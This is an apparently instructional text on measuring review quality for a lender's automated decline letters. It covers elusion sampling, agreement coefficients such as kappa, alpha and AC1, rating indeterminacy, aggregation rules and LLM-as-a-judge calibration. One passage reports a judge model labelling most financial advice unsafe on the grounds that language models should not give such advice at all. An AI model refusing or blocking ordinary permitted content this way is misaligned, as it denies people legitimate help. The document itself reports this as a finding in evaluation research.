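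Legal document review can combine a targeted search with a valid estimate. Lawyers often use software to sort large collections of documents and read only those it marks as relevant. In elusion testing, they also review a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the software missed. Consilio's *Validating GenAI-Assisted Review Results* (2024), a blog post by a company that provides such services, describes this as an ordinary estimate of prevalence in the unreviewed set.

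The lender could apply the same test to letters. Suppose staff flag 2,000 drafts a year as doubtful, and reviewers read all of them and find 400 material errors. They then read a random sample of 300 from the other 38,000 and find three. That 1% error rate implies about 380 missed errors in the unflagged letters, so staff had flagged only about half of the estimated 780 errors. This estimate is very uncertain, because the exact upper bound for three errors in 300 letters is 2.56%. At that rate, there would be about 970 missed errors, and staff would have flagged only 29% of the total.

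The flagged and unflagged letters are two strata, and the lender has read every flagged letter. Adding the 400 errors found there to the estimated 380 among the unflagged letters gives about 780 in 40,000, or just under 2%. Without the random sample of unflagged letters, the lender could have concluded only that the error rate was at least 1%.

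## Measuring how far reviewers agree

If one reviewer would pass a letter that another would fail, the measured error rate depends partly on who happened to read which letters. To find out how serious this is, the lender can have two people judge the same 100 letters without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose they produce these results:

| | Reviewer B passes | Reviewer B fails |
|---|---|---|
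| Reviewer A passes | 92 | 3 |
| Reviewer A fails | 3 | 2 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict, here 94%. It works for any set of categories but does not correct for chance agreement. Despite the high figure, the reviewers agreed on only two of the eight letters that at least one of them failed. As with the HealthBench physicians, chance alone would produce much of the 94% agreement.

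### Allowing for chance

Most agreement coefficients have the form

(*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they calculate *P*ₑ. Nobody observes this number directly. As Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, point out, it follows from a model of how reviewers would have voted if there were no real agreement between them.

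Cohen's kappa (κ) is for two reviewers who sort items into categories. Its model of chance is that each reviewer hands out verdicts at random, at that reviewer's own actual rate. Both reviewers here passed 95 letters, so

*P*ₑ = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of reviewers per letter. If *n* reviewers judge letter *i*, and *n*ᵢⱼ of them choose category *j*, the share of pairs who agree on that letter is

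*P*ᵢ = Σⱼ *n*ᵢⱼ(*n*ᵢⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

For example, when two of three reviewers pass a letter, one pair in three agrees. *P*ₒ is the average share of agreeing pairs over all letters. *P*ₑ is Σ *p*ⱼ², where *p*ⱼ is the share of all verdicts that fall in category *j*, so it assumes that every reviewer uses each category at the same pooled rate. The lender's table again gives 0.37.

Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement:

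α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected between two verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool. The pool contains 190 passes and 10 fails, so two random verdicts differ with probability 2 × 190 × 10 / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.0955, and α = 1 − 0.06 / 0.0955 ≈ 0.37. Alpha can be calculated for any number of reviewers, for categories or scores, and when some reviewers skipped some letters.

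*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of these measures, describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when there are two reviewers and no missing ratings. Menzner and Leidner's derivation shows that alpha instead matches Fleiss' kappa, the pooled version, apart from a small-sample adjustment. The two kappas differ when one reviewer is stricter than the other. If reviewer B had failed all six letters on which the two disagreed, Cohen's kappa would rise to 0.38, while Fleiss' kappa would stay at 0.37.

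Gwet's AC1 is for two or more reviewers and categories, and also tolerates missing ratings. With *q* categories, and π the average share of verdicts in each, its chance term is

*P*ₑ = Σ π(1 − π) / (*q* − 1).

For pass and fail this is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 = (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.93. The lender can therefore report a coefficient of either 0.37 or 0.93 for the same 100 letters.

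### Why rare failures lower kappa

The next table compares the lender's result with two others that have the same raw agreement.

| Both pass | Both fail | Split | Raw agreement | Cohen's κ | α | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 2 | 6 (3 each way) | 94% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 47 | 47 | 6 (3 each way) | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 94 | 0 | 6 (only B fails) | 94% | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.94 |

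In the second row, reviewers fail half the letters, so chance would produce 50% agreement. The reviewers' agreement is 44 points above that, out of a possible 50. In the first row, chance would produce 90.5% agreement, and the reviewers' agreement is only 3.5 points higher, out of a possible 9.5. Each split letter lowers kappa by 0.02 when verdicts are balanced and by about 0.105 when 5% are fails. This is called the prevalence effect, or the kappa paradox. For pass/fail verdicts, AC1's chance term is one minus the chance term in Fleiss' kappa, so both terms are 50% when half the verdicts are fails, and they move apart as failures become rarer.

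The lender's choice of coefficient matters less when verdicts are spread more evenly. *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a textbook chapter by Kilem Gwet, who devised AC1, includes a set of ratings with 62% raw agreement for which five unweighted coefficients all fall between 0.46 and 0.51. But a lender about to release a system hopes reviewers will fail very few letters, so it should expect the coefficients to diverge.

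In the third row, reviewer A passes everything, so Cohen's kappa is zero however many letters B fails. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms reported on social media, obtained values of 0.000 in this way, attributed them to the paradox, and pointed to high raw agreement and AC1 instead. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reported a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for the first and all 14 for the second. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, or zero divided by zero if everyone always chose the same score, so the second zero is presumably a convention.

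Raters seldom disagreed, as both studies report. But a reviewer who passes every letter has not shown that they can recognise a bad one, so an agreement score of zero is not absurd.

### The case for and against AC1

Gwet objects that kappa's chance term assumes random voting on every item, whereas real reviewers guess only on the hard ones. A reviewer who checks a letter against the decision record and finds that they match is not guessing. AC1 is meant to estimate how often reviewers would agree if the items they agreed on by luck were removed. Gwet concedes that hard items are difficult to tell from easy ones, so the formula has to rely on assumptions about them.

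Menzner and Leidner support this view with the example of aircraft engineers, who leave most boxes on a defect checklist unticked. Confirming that there is no defect is a real part of their job. Menzner and Leidner also cite simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less between samples than kappa did. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues, 2026) uses AC1 for yes/no ratings because six of its rating items had a base rate of at least 85% in some condition.

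The main argument against AC1 is that it can be high even when reviewers agree only by chance. Two reviewers who each passed 95% of letters at random would agree on 90.5% of them. Their kappa would be 0, but their AC1 would be about 0.90, only slightly below the 0.93 of the reviewers who actually reviewed the letters. Menzner and Leidner warn about this property and cite Vach and Gerke's argument that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is being measured rather than fixing the problem with kappa.

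A low kappa can also reflect a real problem. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 80% of bad letters and wrongly fails 3% of good ones, with independent mistakes. The expected results depend heavily on how many letters are bad:

| Share of letters that are bad | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Share of a reviewer's fails that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 0.61 | 0.63 | 4% |
| 2% | 94% | 0.27 | 0.93 | 65% |

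The reviewers are equally skilled in both rows, but a "fail" verdict is much less likely to be correct in the second. Kappa falls accordingly, while AC1 rises. The example also shows why a coefficient from a training round with many planted errors can't replace one from the real review.

The lender can avoid some of this argument by calculating agreement separately for each verdict. For fails, the formula is

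2 × both fail / (2 × both fail + split) = 4 / 10 = 40%,

and the same calculation for passes gives 97%. When one reviewer fails a letter, the other agrees only 40% of the time. Since the lender is looking for material errors, this is probably the most useful figure in the table.

The disagreement also affects the estimated error rate. If all six split letters were false alarms, two of the 100 letters were bad. If every fail verdict was correct and the reviewers missed errors independently, each reviewer caught 40% of the bad letters, and there were about 12 or 13 in total. The lender needs someone to settle the split letters before it can tell whether the error rate is closer to 2% or 12%.

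The same effect appears in the human grades of search results that Schmidt and colleagues collected. Annotators judged whether a document fully resolved the query, and answered yes in only 11.8% of cases. Kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. Together these figures imply raw agreement of about 88%, but when one annotator answered yes, a second did so only about 48% of the time. Verdicts on which of two ranked lists an annotator's grades favoured were split almost evenly. Raw agreement on these verdicts was lower, at 72.1%, but kappa was slightly higher, at 0.421.

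Alpha is a sensible main coefficient for the lender because it can handle several reviewers and skipped letters, and AC1 can serve as a secondary figure. The lender should settle this choice, along with the rest of the plan, before anyone sees the results, as Menzner and Leidner also advise.

### Graded scores

With graded scores, a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa takes this into account for two reviewers:

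κ_w = 1 − Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*p*ᵢⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ.

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the share of letters that the first reviewer scores *i* and the second scores *j*, *a*ᵢ is the share that the first reviewer scores *i*, and *b*ⱼ is the share that the second scores *j*. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is usually the distance between the two scores or its square. With squared distances, a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap. As with Cohen's kappa, chance means that each reviewer picks scores at random but uses each score as often as they actually did.

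Alpha can also account for how far apart scores are. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), three raters scored 43 answers from a university chatbot for correctness on a scale of 0 to 2. The raters were unanimous on 55.8% of answers. Alpha for ordered scores was 0.687, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.519, because it treats any difference in scores as full disagreement and the raters often split between 1 and 2.

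Weighting doesn't remove the prevalence effect. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated the form of legal summaries. They gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and were never more than a point apart, yet weighted kappa was −0.11 because one score made up most of the ratings.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores from two or more reviewers. In its simplest form, it is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between letters:

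ICC = σ²(letters) / (σ²(letters) + σ²(error)).

The intraclass correlation compares disagreement with the spread between letters, not with a model of random voting, so it also falls when all the letters are about equally good. James lists several versions, which differ in how they treat reviewers. If one reviewer always scores a point lower than another, the absolute-agreement version falls but the consistency version doesn't. A lender with a fixed pass mark needs the absolute-agreement version, because a consistently stricter reviewer would fail more letters.

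| Measure | Reviewers and data | Missing ratings | What counts as chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Pairs of reviewers; categories | Uses only letters that both rated | Nothing |
| Cohen's kappa | Two; categories | No | Random verdicts at each reviewer's own rate |
| Fleiss' kappa | Equal number per letter; categories | No | Random verdicts at the pooled rate |
| Weighted kappa | Two; ordered scores | No | As Cohen's kappa, with larger gaps counting more |
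| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more; categories or scores | Yes | Verdicts paired at random from the pool |
| Gwet's AC1 (AC2 for scores) | Two or more; categories or scores | Yes | Lucky agreement on hard items only |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more; numerical scores | Yes, with suitable software | No chance term; compares error with the spread between letters |

### One reviewer or the average of several

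Averaging several reviewers' scores makes the result more reliable because their random errors partly cancel out. If the errors are independent, the average of *k* scores has an error variance of σ²(error)/*k*, while the real differences between letters stay the same. For a single-score reliability of *r*, the reliability of the average is therefore

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

which is known as the Spearman–Brown formula.

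Schmidt and colleagues report an alpha of 0.571 for a single annotator's grade, on a scale from 0 to 4, and an ICC of 0.802 for the average grade of a panel of at least three annotators. Although alpha and the ICC are different coefficients, the Spearman-Brown formula explains nearly all of the gap, since it gives 0.80 for *r* = 0.571 and *k* = 3.

Their analyses used panel averages and majority verdicts, and the higher figure applies to the averages. If the lender has one reviewer per letter, it should report the reliability of a single verdict, even if it used a panel to measure agreement. Raising reliability from 0.37 for one reviewer to 0.80 would take about seven reviewers per letter, and a clearer rubric would probably cost less.

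### Cut-offs and uncertainty

The best-known labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline. The labels do not apply to AC1, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. Using them for AC1 anyway would change the label for the lender's agreement from "fair" to "almost perfect".

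Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80. These limits are also a matter of judgement, and he said the standard should depend on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do. By his standard, the single grades in Schmidt and colleagues' study were not reliable enough.

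A fixed cut-off is also harder to meet when fewer letters fail. Reviewers can reach a kappa of 0.80 while disagreeing on ten letters in 100 if half the letters fail, but on only one if 5% fail. James cites Wong and colleagues, who consider universal thresholds too rigid for subjective tasks and prefer to compare agreement with the level found when the study is repeated. The lender could do something similar by having a second pair of reviewers judge the same letters.

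Before comparing its kappa with any cut-off, the lender should calculate a confidence interval. The usual large-sample formula gives these results for the two tables with evenly divided splits:

| Letters reviewed twice | Share of verdicts that are fails | Kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0.88 | 0.79 to 0.97 |
| 100 | 5% | 0.37 | −0.03 to 0.77 |
| 50 | 5% | 0.37 | −0.19 to 0.93 |

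With 100 letters and few failures, the confidence interval for kappa runs from below chance to the top of Landis and Koch's "substantial" range. Reviewing 50 letters a second time, as in the earlier plan for 250, is enough to expose a badly flawed rubric but not to estimate kappa precisely. To estimate kappa to within 0.1, the lender would need about 1,600 letters reviewed twice at a 5% failure rate, or about 87 at a 50% failure rate.

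The interval is so wide because it depends on a handful of letters. If the reviewers had agreed on failing four letters instead of two, with the same six splits, kappa would have been 0.54. With no shared fails, it would have been −0.03. The large-sample formula is also unreliable with such small counts. The bootstrap is an alternative. It repeatedly draws 100 letters from the original 100 with replacement, keeps each letter's verdicts together and recalculates the coefficient. But about 13% of those samples would contain neither of the two letters that both reviewers failed, so the bootstrap can't make up for having so few shared fails.

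The lender can learn more about its fails by also having a second reviewer check every letter that the first reviewer failed. It should keep these letters separate from the random double reviews, or reweight them, because adding them directly would change the share of fails and therefore the coefficient.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

High agreement shows that reviewers apply the rubric the same way, but they may all be applying it wrongly. If a trainer tells both reviewers that "limited credit experience" is an acceptable way to describe a recent default, they will pass the same bad letters and agree perfectly. Reviewers can also agree on wrong judgments when they skip the decision record because the letters read well.

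An automated judge's scores can become less accurate with little change in alpha. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025), GPT-4o scored the same answers five times. When it had scoring criteria and a reference answer, the repeated scores had an alpha of 0.908, and their average had a correlation of 0.666 with human scores. With both aids removed, alpha was still 0.896, but the correlation fell to 0.487.

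To detect mistakes the reviewers share, the lender needs evidence from outside the group, such as planted errors or an independent check against the decision records. The lender also needs to investigate low agreement before blaming the reviewers, since more than one verdict is sometimes defensible.

### What to report

The lender should report agreement separately for false, missing and invented reasons, as well as for the overall verdict. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, for example, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) assessed agreement on each of 103 criteria for grading student answers. Pooling criteria can hide disagreement about a rare one. Menzner and Leidner show that a pooled coefficient of the Fleiss type weights each yes/no criterion by 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of "yes" verdicts. If reviewers marked false reasons in 4% of letters, missing reasons in 3%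 and invented reasons in 0.5%, the last criterion would contribute only about 7% of the weight, so reviewers could disagree about nearly every invented reason without changing the pooled coefficient much.

Raw agreement should be reported alongside the chance-corrected coefficient, which is hard to interpret when one verdict dominates. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement for this reason. The full table of verdicts is even more useful because readers can calculate any other coefficient from it. All of these figures should come from the verdicts reviewers gave before discussing their differences.

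For the overall verdict in the example, the lender's entry could look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Letters judged by both reviewers | 100, drawn at random |
| Verdicts before discussion | 92 both pass, 2 both fail, 3 only A fails, 3 only B fails |
| Raw agreement | 94% |
| Agreement on fails | 40% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, chosen in advance | 0.37 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.77) |
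| AC1, for comparison | 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.99) |
| Verdict used for the error rate | One reviewer per letter, with a senior reviewer settling known splits |

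## When reviewers disagree and none is wrong

In the lender's double review, two reviewers gave different verdicts on six of 100 letters. A senior reviewer can settle those six, but the lender also needs to know why the reviewers disagreed, because the remedy depends on the cause. One reviewer may have made a mistake, the rubric may be unclear, one reviewer may know something the other doesn't, or both verdicts may be defensible.

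### Finding the cause of a disagreement

A slip is a verdict the reviewer would take back after a second look, for instance because they misread a date. Baumartz and colleagues list fatigue and halo effects among the known weaknesses of human graders. In a halo effect, a good general impression raises the marks for everything else, so reviewers may check a well-written letter less strictly.

Having reviewers judge some letters again a few weeks later shows how common slips are. If two reviewers each give the wrong verdict at random on 3% of letters, they will disagree on about 6%, and each will contradict their own earlier verdicts on about 6%. When the two rates are similar like this, slips could explain all the disagreement. If reviewers rarely contradict themselves but often contradict each other, there must be another cause. With only 100 letters this comparison is rough, since even a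 difference between six contradictions and one could be due to chance.

Discussion reveals unclear criteria if each reviewer first writes down which rule they applied. Suppose the record lists late payments on a car loan as a main reason for the decision, and the letter says "your recent repayment record". The lender's rubric counts a reason as missing if it is so vague that the applicant could not identify it. One reviewer may have asked whether this applicant could identify it, and another whether a typical applicant could. After clarifying the rule, the lender should test it with reviewers who were not in the discussion, because those who took part may agree only out of deference to a senior colleague.

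To detect differences in expertise, the lender can have underwriters and customer service staff judge the same letters. If people agree within each group but the groups differ, the lender can explain the relevant credit rule to the customer service staff and have them judge again. If their verdicts now match the underwriters', they had disagreed because they didn't know the rule. If the groups still differ, they may be applying different standards, and more training is unlikely to bring them into agreement.

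Some disagreements remain after all these checks. Suppose the applicant with the vague letter has three loans and paid late on only one. Both reviewers have read the whole record, apply the same rule and stand by their verdicts. The lender can then ask each whether a careful colleague could reasonably have chosen the other verdict. If both say yes, forcing them to agree would not make either verdict more correct.

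### Forced choices and response sets

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases in which a reviewer may consider more than one rating of the same item correct. This differs from disagreement between people because a single reviewer can face it. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* describes two causes, ambiguity and vagueness. A task is ambiguous if it lacks context, such as whether the applicant already knows about the late payments, and vague if a concept is poorly defined, as "could not identify" is in the lender's rubric.

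Most reviews use forced choice, in which reviewers must pick one rating even if they find two defensible. Reviewers can instead mark every rating they find defensible, and Guerdan and colleagues call the ratings a reviewer marks a response set. For a pass/fail verdict, the possible response sets are "pass", "fail" and "both".

Forced choice loses information. Let *a* be the share of reviewers who would mark only "fail", *b* the share who would mark "both", and *φ* the share of that second group who choose "fail" when they have to pick. Then

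share who choose "fail" = *a* + *φb*,

share who find "fail" defensible = *a* + *b*.

Suppose three reviewers must each choose pass or fail for the vague letter, and two pass it while one fails it. If none of them would have marked "both" if allowed, one in three finds a fail defensible. If one of those who passed it would have marked "both", two in three do, but the forced verdicts are the same. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even an unlimited number of forced ratings can't recover the response sets (all the ratings each reviewer finds reasonable) unless the task is "fully specified", meaning that its instructions tell reviewers what to do when several ratings seem correct. One way is to add a "maybe" option and tell reviewers to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

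The lender's "cannot decide" option is for incomplete or contradictory records, so the lender would need another option for letters where the record is complete and both verdicts are defensible.

### How forced choice can favour the wrong judge

Requiring reviewers to choose a single rating loses information that matters when an organisation compares automated judges, because it usually chooses the judge whose ratings agree most often with human ratings. Suppose a judge and a human both find "toxic" and "not toxic" defensible for the same output, but the judge tends to choose "toxic" and the human tends to choose "not toxic". They would give the same answer if asked for every rating they find defensible, but would be counted as disagreeing if each had to choose one.

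Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with nine commercial language models and 11 rating tasks. The tasks used existing datasets and covered the toxicity of online comments, the quality and accuracy of summaries, the quality of chatbot replies, and whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers collected both forced choices and response sets from the models. They then selected the judge that best matched people's forced choices and checked how well it would work for deciding which outputs to block and for estimating how many outputs had a given property. Judges chosen this way performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

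An earlier version of the paper, with eight models, describes the toxicity task in more detail. Under forced choice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh. But Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions to block or allow comments were 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small's. For judging whether summaries were fluent, one forced-choice measure favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, although that model's estimate of the share of fluent summaries was off by 28 percentage points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. On one of the sentence tasks, though, the same judge came first on both a forced-choice measure and the accuracy of its estimates.

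The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers simulated their response sets, which required a large assumption. They assumed that a certain share of people who chose the negative rating, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. They repeated the analysis with different shares, using a range based on the models' own behaviour. For fluency, the estimated share ran from 10% to 53% depending on the model. The toxicity comments were also not typical, because the researchers selected ones on which people had agreed relatively little. The experiment shows convincingly that forced choice can select a poor judge, but the 30% figure is not an estimate for decline letters.

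In the same experiments, this remedy needed only about 100 pairs of ratings, each with a forced choice and a response set, to select judges almost as good as those chosen with complete response sets. The lender could collect such pairs, but only a few of 100 randomly chosen letters might be disputed. It would learn more by adding letters on which reviewers had disagreed, as long as it excluded them when calculating the error rate.

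### How widely ratings can vary

Three reviewers can easily agree even when qualified reviewers as a whole are divided. If 70% of all qualified reviewers would pass a letter and 30% would fail it, three chosen at random would be unanimous about 37% of the time.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected far more ratings per item than usual. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains about 26,000 real chatbot requests that have no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. For 50 requests, 25 people rated each of 15 model-written responses per request from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings. The researchers also collected 12,500 comparisons, with 25 people choosing between the two responses in each pair.

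People often disagreed. The researchers measured the disagreement with Shannon entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same rating and highest when ratings are spread evenly over all the options. Many comparisons had high entropy, and for some pairs of responses the votes were split almost evenly among all the options. The ratings from 1 to 5 varied similarly.

The researchers then compared average human ratings with scores from 56 language models based on how predictable each response was, scores from six reward models (which developers use to train chatbots towards preferred answers), and ratings from four automated judges. All three kinds of score correlated less strongly with human ratings where people disagreed most or where responses were of similar quality. For example, scores from one language model, Qwen2.5-72B, had a correlation of 0.38 with human ratings over all 750 pairs,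 but 0.15 over the 123 most disputed pairs.

Part of that drop would probably occur with any automated score. Disputed responses tend to have average ratings near the middle of the scale, which leaves little real difference between them for a score to track. Those averages are also less precise when people disagree strongly. The result is still a useful warning that a judge's overall correlation with people is weak evidence of how it handles disputed cases.

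Infinity-Chat shows how much people differ, and the earlier DICES dataset was designed to help researchers study which people differ. *DICES Dataset* (2023) argues that work on chatbot safety had neglected differences between populations, and it provides conversations rated for safety by a large, demographically diverse group. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) explains that DICES treats differences between raters as diversity rather than bias.

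One part of the dataset contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. *SimBench* (2025), which uses the data to test how well models simulate human answers, reports that 173 raters from the United States and India judged the last reply in each conversation, giving an average of about 72 answers per question. The dataset also records the raters' gender, age group and education. In one conversation, a person says they are fine and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters had to say whether the reply was unsafe for any reason. One rater could read it as polite, and another as cold toward someone who might be in distress.

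Attributing such differences to background requires many reviewers. If 36 people from each country rate one conversation, a gap of up to about 23 percentage points between the countries could be due to chance. Two or three reviewers per letter can reveal a disagreement, but they can't show that applicants from different groups would see the letter differently.

### Settling a rating

The lender still has to report an error rate. In a sample of 300 letters, a letter that two reviewers pass and one fails adds nothing to that rate under a majority vote. It adds a third of a percentage point if the lender uses the most severe verdict, and a ninth of a point if the letter counts as one-third of a failure. If an expert decides, it adds either nothing or a third of a point.

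These differences add up. Suppose three reviewers judge all 300 letters. They unanimously fail 3, vote two to one to pass 12, and unanimously pass the other 285.

| Rule | Failures counted | Reported error rate | Letters per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 | 1.0% | 400 |
| Average of all verdicts | 7 | 2.3% | about 930 |
| Expert adjudication, if the expert fails five of the 12 | 8 | 2.7% | about 1,070 |
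| Most severe verdict | 15 | 5.0% | 2,000 |

If the acceptance limit is three errors in 300 letters, the system passes under a majority vote and fails under every other rule in the table, so the choice of rule belongs in the lender's written plan.

A majority vote is good at removing independent false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly fails 3% of good letters, a majority of three wrongly fails only about 0.3%. It also works well for material errors that most reviewers notice. But if each reviewer independently catches only 40% of bad letters, a majority of three catches just 35%.

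Using the most severe verdict catches more bad letters, but it also includes every reviewer's false alarms. With the same 3% false-alarm rate, three reviewers would fail 8.7% of good letters, and ten would fail 26%. The reported error rate can therefore rise just because the lender hired more reviewers. This rule is more useful for deciding which letters to hold for a second look than for estimating how many are wrong.

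Expert adjudication suits disputes with a discoverable answer, such as whether an underwriter really relied on unstable income. It is less convincing when both verdicts are defensible, because the expert only adds another opinion. The lender can check which kind of dispute it has by having two experts judge the same disputed letters separately. If the experts also disagree, the dispute probably doesn't come from a lack of knowledge.

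The whole distribution preserves the most information. Its average is also the result the lender could expect from one randomly chosen reviewer per letter. But a letter either complies or doesn't, so somebody still has to decide how many fail verdicts are too many. Guerdan and colleagues suggest an explicit threshold for response sets. For instance, the lender could fail a letter if at least half the reviewers mark "fail" as defensible. The vague letter would then fail if one of the reviewers who passed it had marked "both", even though the majority voted to pass it.

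### One standard or several

The case for a single standard is strong in regulated uses. If two letters state the same ground in the same wording, they should not get different verdicts because different people checked them. A lender also can't tell an examiner that a missing reason is a matter of perspective. On this view, persistent disagreement means the rubric needs work. For the vague letter, the lender could require every reason about late payments to name the account and the period. Reviewers would no longer have to guess what the applicant could work out, and the applicant would receive a better letter.

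However, a stricter rubric can produce agreement by leaving out the difficult question. If the lender passed any reason copied from an approved list, reviewers would hardly ever disagree, but some of those reasons might still confuse applicants. Guerdan and colleagues also recommend clearer instructions where possible, but they say in the notes to their published code that refining definitions rarely removes indeterminacy for properties such as helpfulness.

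The opposing view is that a single verdict can hide the judgements of the people most affected. Guerdan and colleagues describe a "perspectivist turn" in language research, which treats disagreement as information to keep. Suppose ten people judge whether a letter is insulting. Eight say no, and the only two who share the applicant's background say yes. A majority vote removes their objection, and reporting that 20% said yes leaves out that both came from that background. Keeping the distribution of answers helps only if the lender also records relevant facts about the reviewers, with their consent, and recruits enough people from each group to distinguish a shared view from individual ones.

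The two approaches suit different criteria. Whether a reason is false or invented depends on the decision record, so the lender should apply a single standard and check the facts when reviewers disagree. Whether a letter is clear, respectful or distressing depends partly on the reader, so the lender should keep those ratings separate and report them by group. Baumartz and colleagues cite a grading study that offers some support for this division. In that study of short student answers, people and language models agreed more on factual criteria than on those requiring inference.

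When checking for missing reasons, reviewers can establish whether a ground appears in the letter at all, but they may reasonably disagree about whether the wording is specific enough. The law still requires specific reasons, and adding a few words takes little effort, so the lender should resolve such doubts in the applicant's favour and reword the letter. The rubric is already frozen for the current sample, so the lender should report the result under its chosen rule and add that the error rate could be from 1% to 5%, depending on how the 12 letters that split the reviewers are counted, before allowing for sampling error.

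## Using an automated judge to reduce human review

A reviewer needs about 50 hours to read 300 letters. A language model acting as an automated judge could rate all 40,000 at little cost if the lender gave it the same applications and decision records that reviewers see. But the judge makes mistakes, so the lender can't rely on its ratings alone to learn how many letters the reviewers would fail. A judge can still save some human review, though often less than you would expect from its accuracy.

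### Checking a judge once and then relying on it

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes a common practice in which evaluators collect expert ratings for a convenient set of outputs and compare them with the judge's. If agreement is high enough, they discard the human ratings and rely on the judge alone from then on. Kim objects that evaluators seldom justify how many outputs they compare, and that high agreement doesn't prove the judge and the experts are rating the same thing.

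A single agreement figure can also hide large differences between criteria. For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), Kumar and colleagues had experts, crowdworkers and language models rate 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Kim reports that weighted kappa between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. The lender's judge might similarly detect invented reasons well but often fail to detect missing ones.

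*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* provides limited evidence of this weakness. In a small manual check, one judge missed the lack of a warning in answers predicting someone's credit score. The researchers found it better at detecting appropriate content than omissions. They also had six models judge whether advice in regulated fields such as finance was safe. The models gave the same answer 74% to 79% of the time, but alpha was slightly below zero in all six languages tested. One model labeled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. A lender could therefore get a very different error rate just by choosing another judge.

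The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same text. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each with identical settings. Alpha between a model's own runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 when the models judged whether summaries were consistent with their source articles, and from 0.27 to 0.56 when they compared pairs of chatbot conversations. In those comparisons, even the most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

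Turning off random sampling makes verdicts repeatable but not more accurate. On the summaries, the best model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries) was 79.4% in a single run with sampling and 79.2% without it. A majority vote over three runs raised it slightly, to 80.6%. These models are well behind the best models of 2026, but the lender should still run its own judge on the same letters several times before using it.

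### Correcting the judge's raw rate

Suppose the judge flags 80% of letters with a material error and 3% of letters without one. If 800 of the 40,000 letters contain a material error, the judge flags 640 of them and 1,176 of the other 39,200. It therefore flags 4.54% of all letters, more than twice the true error rate of 2%.

The lender can correct the flag rate *p* with the formula it used for planted errors, where *s* and *f* are now the shares of bad and good letters that the judge flags. The true error rate θ is

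(*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.0454 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 2%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

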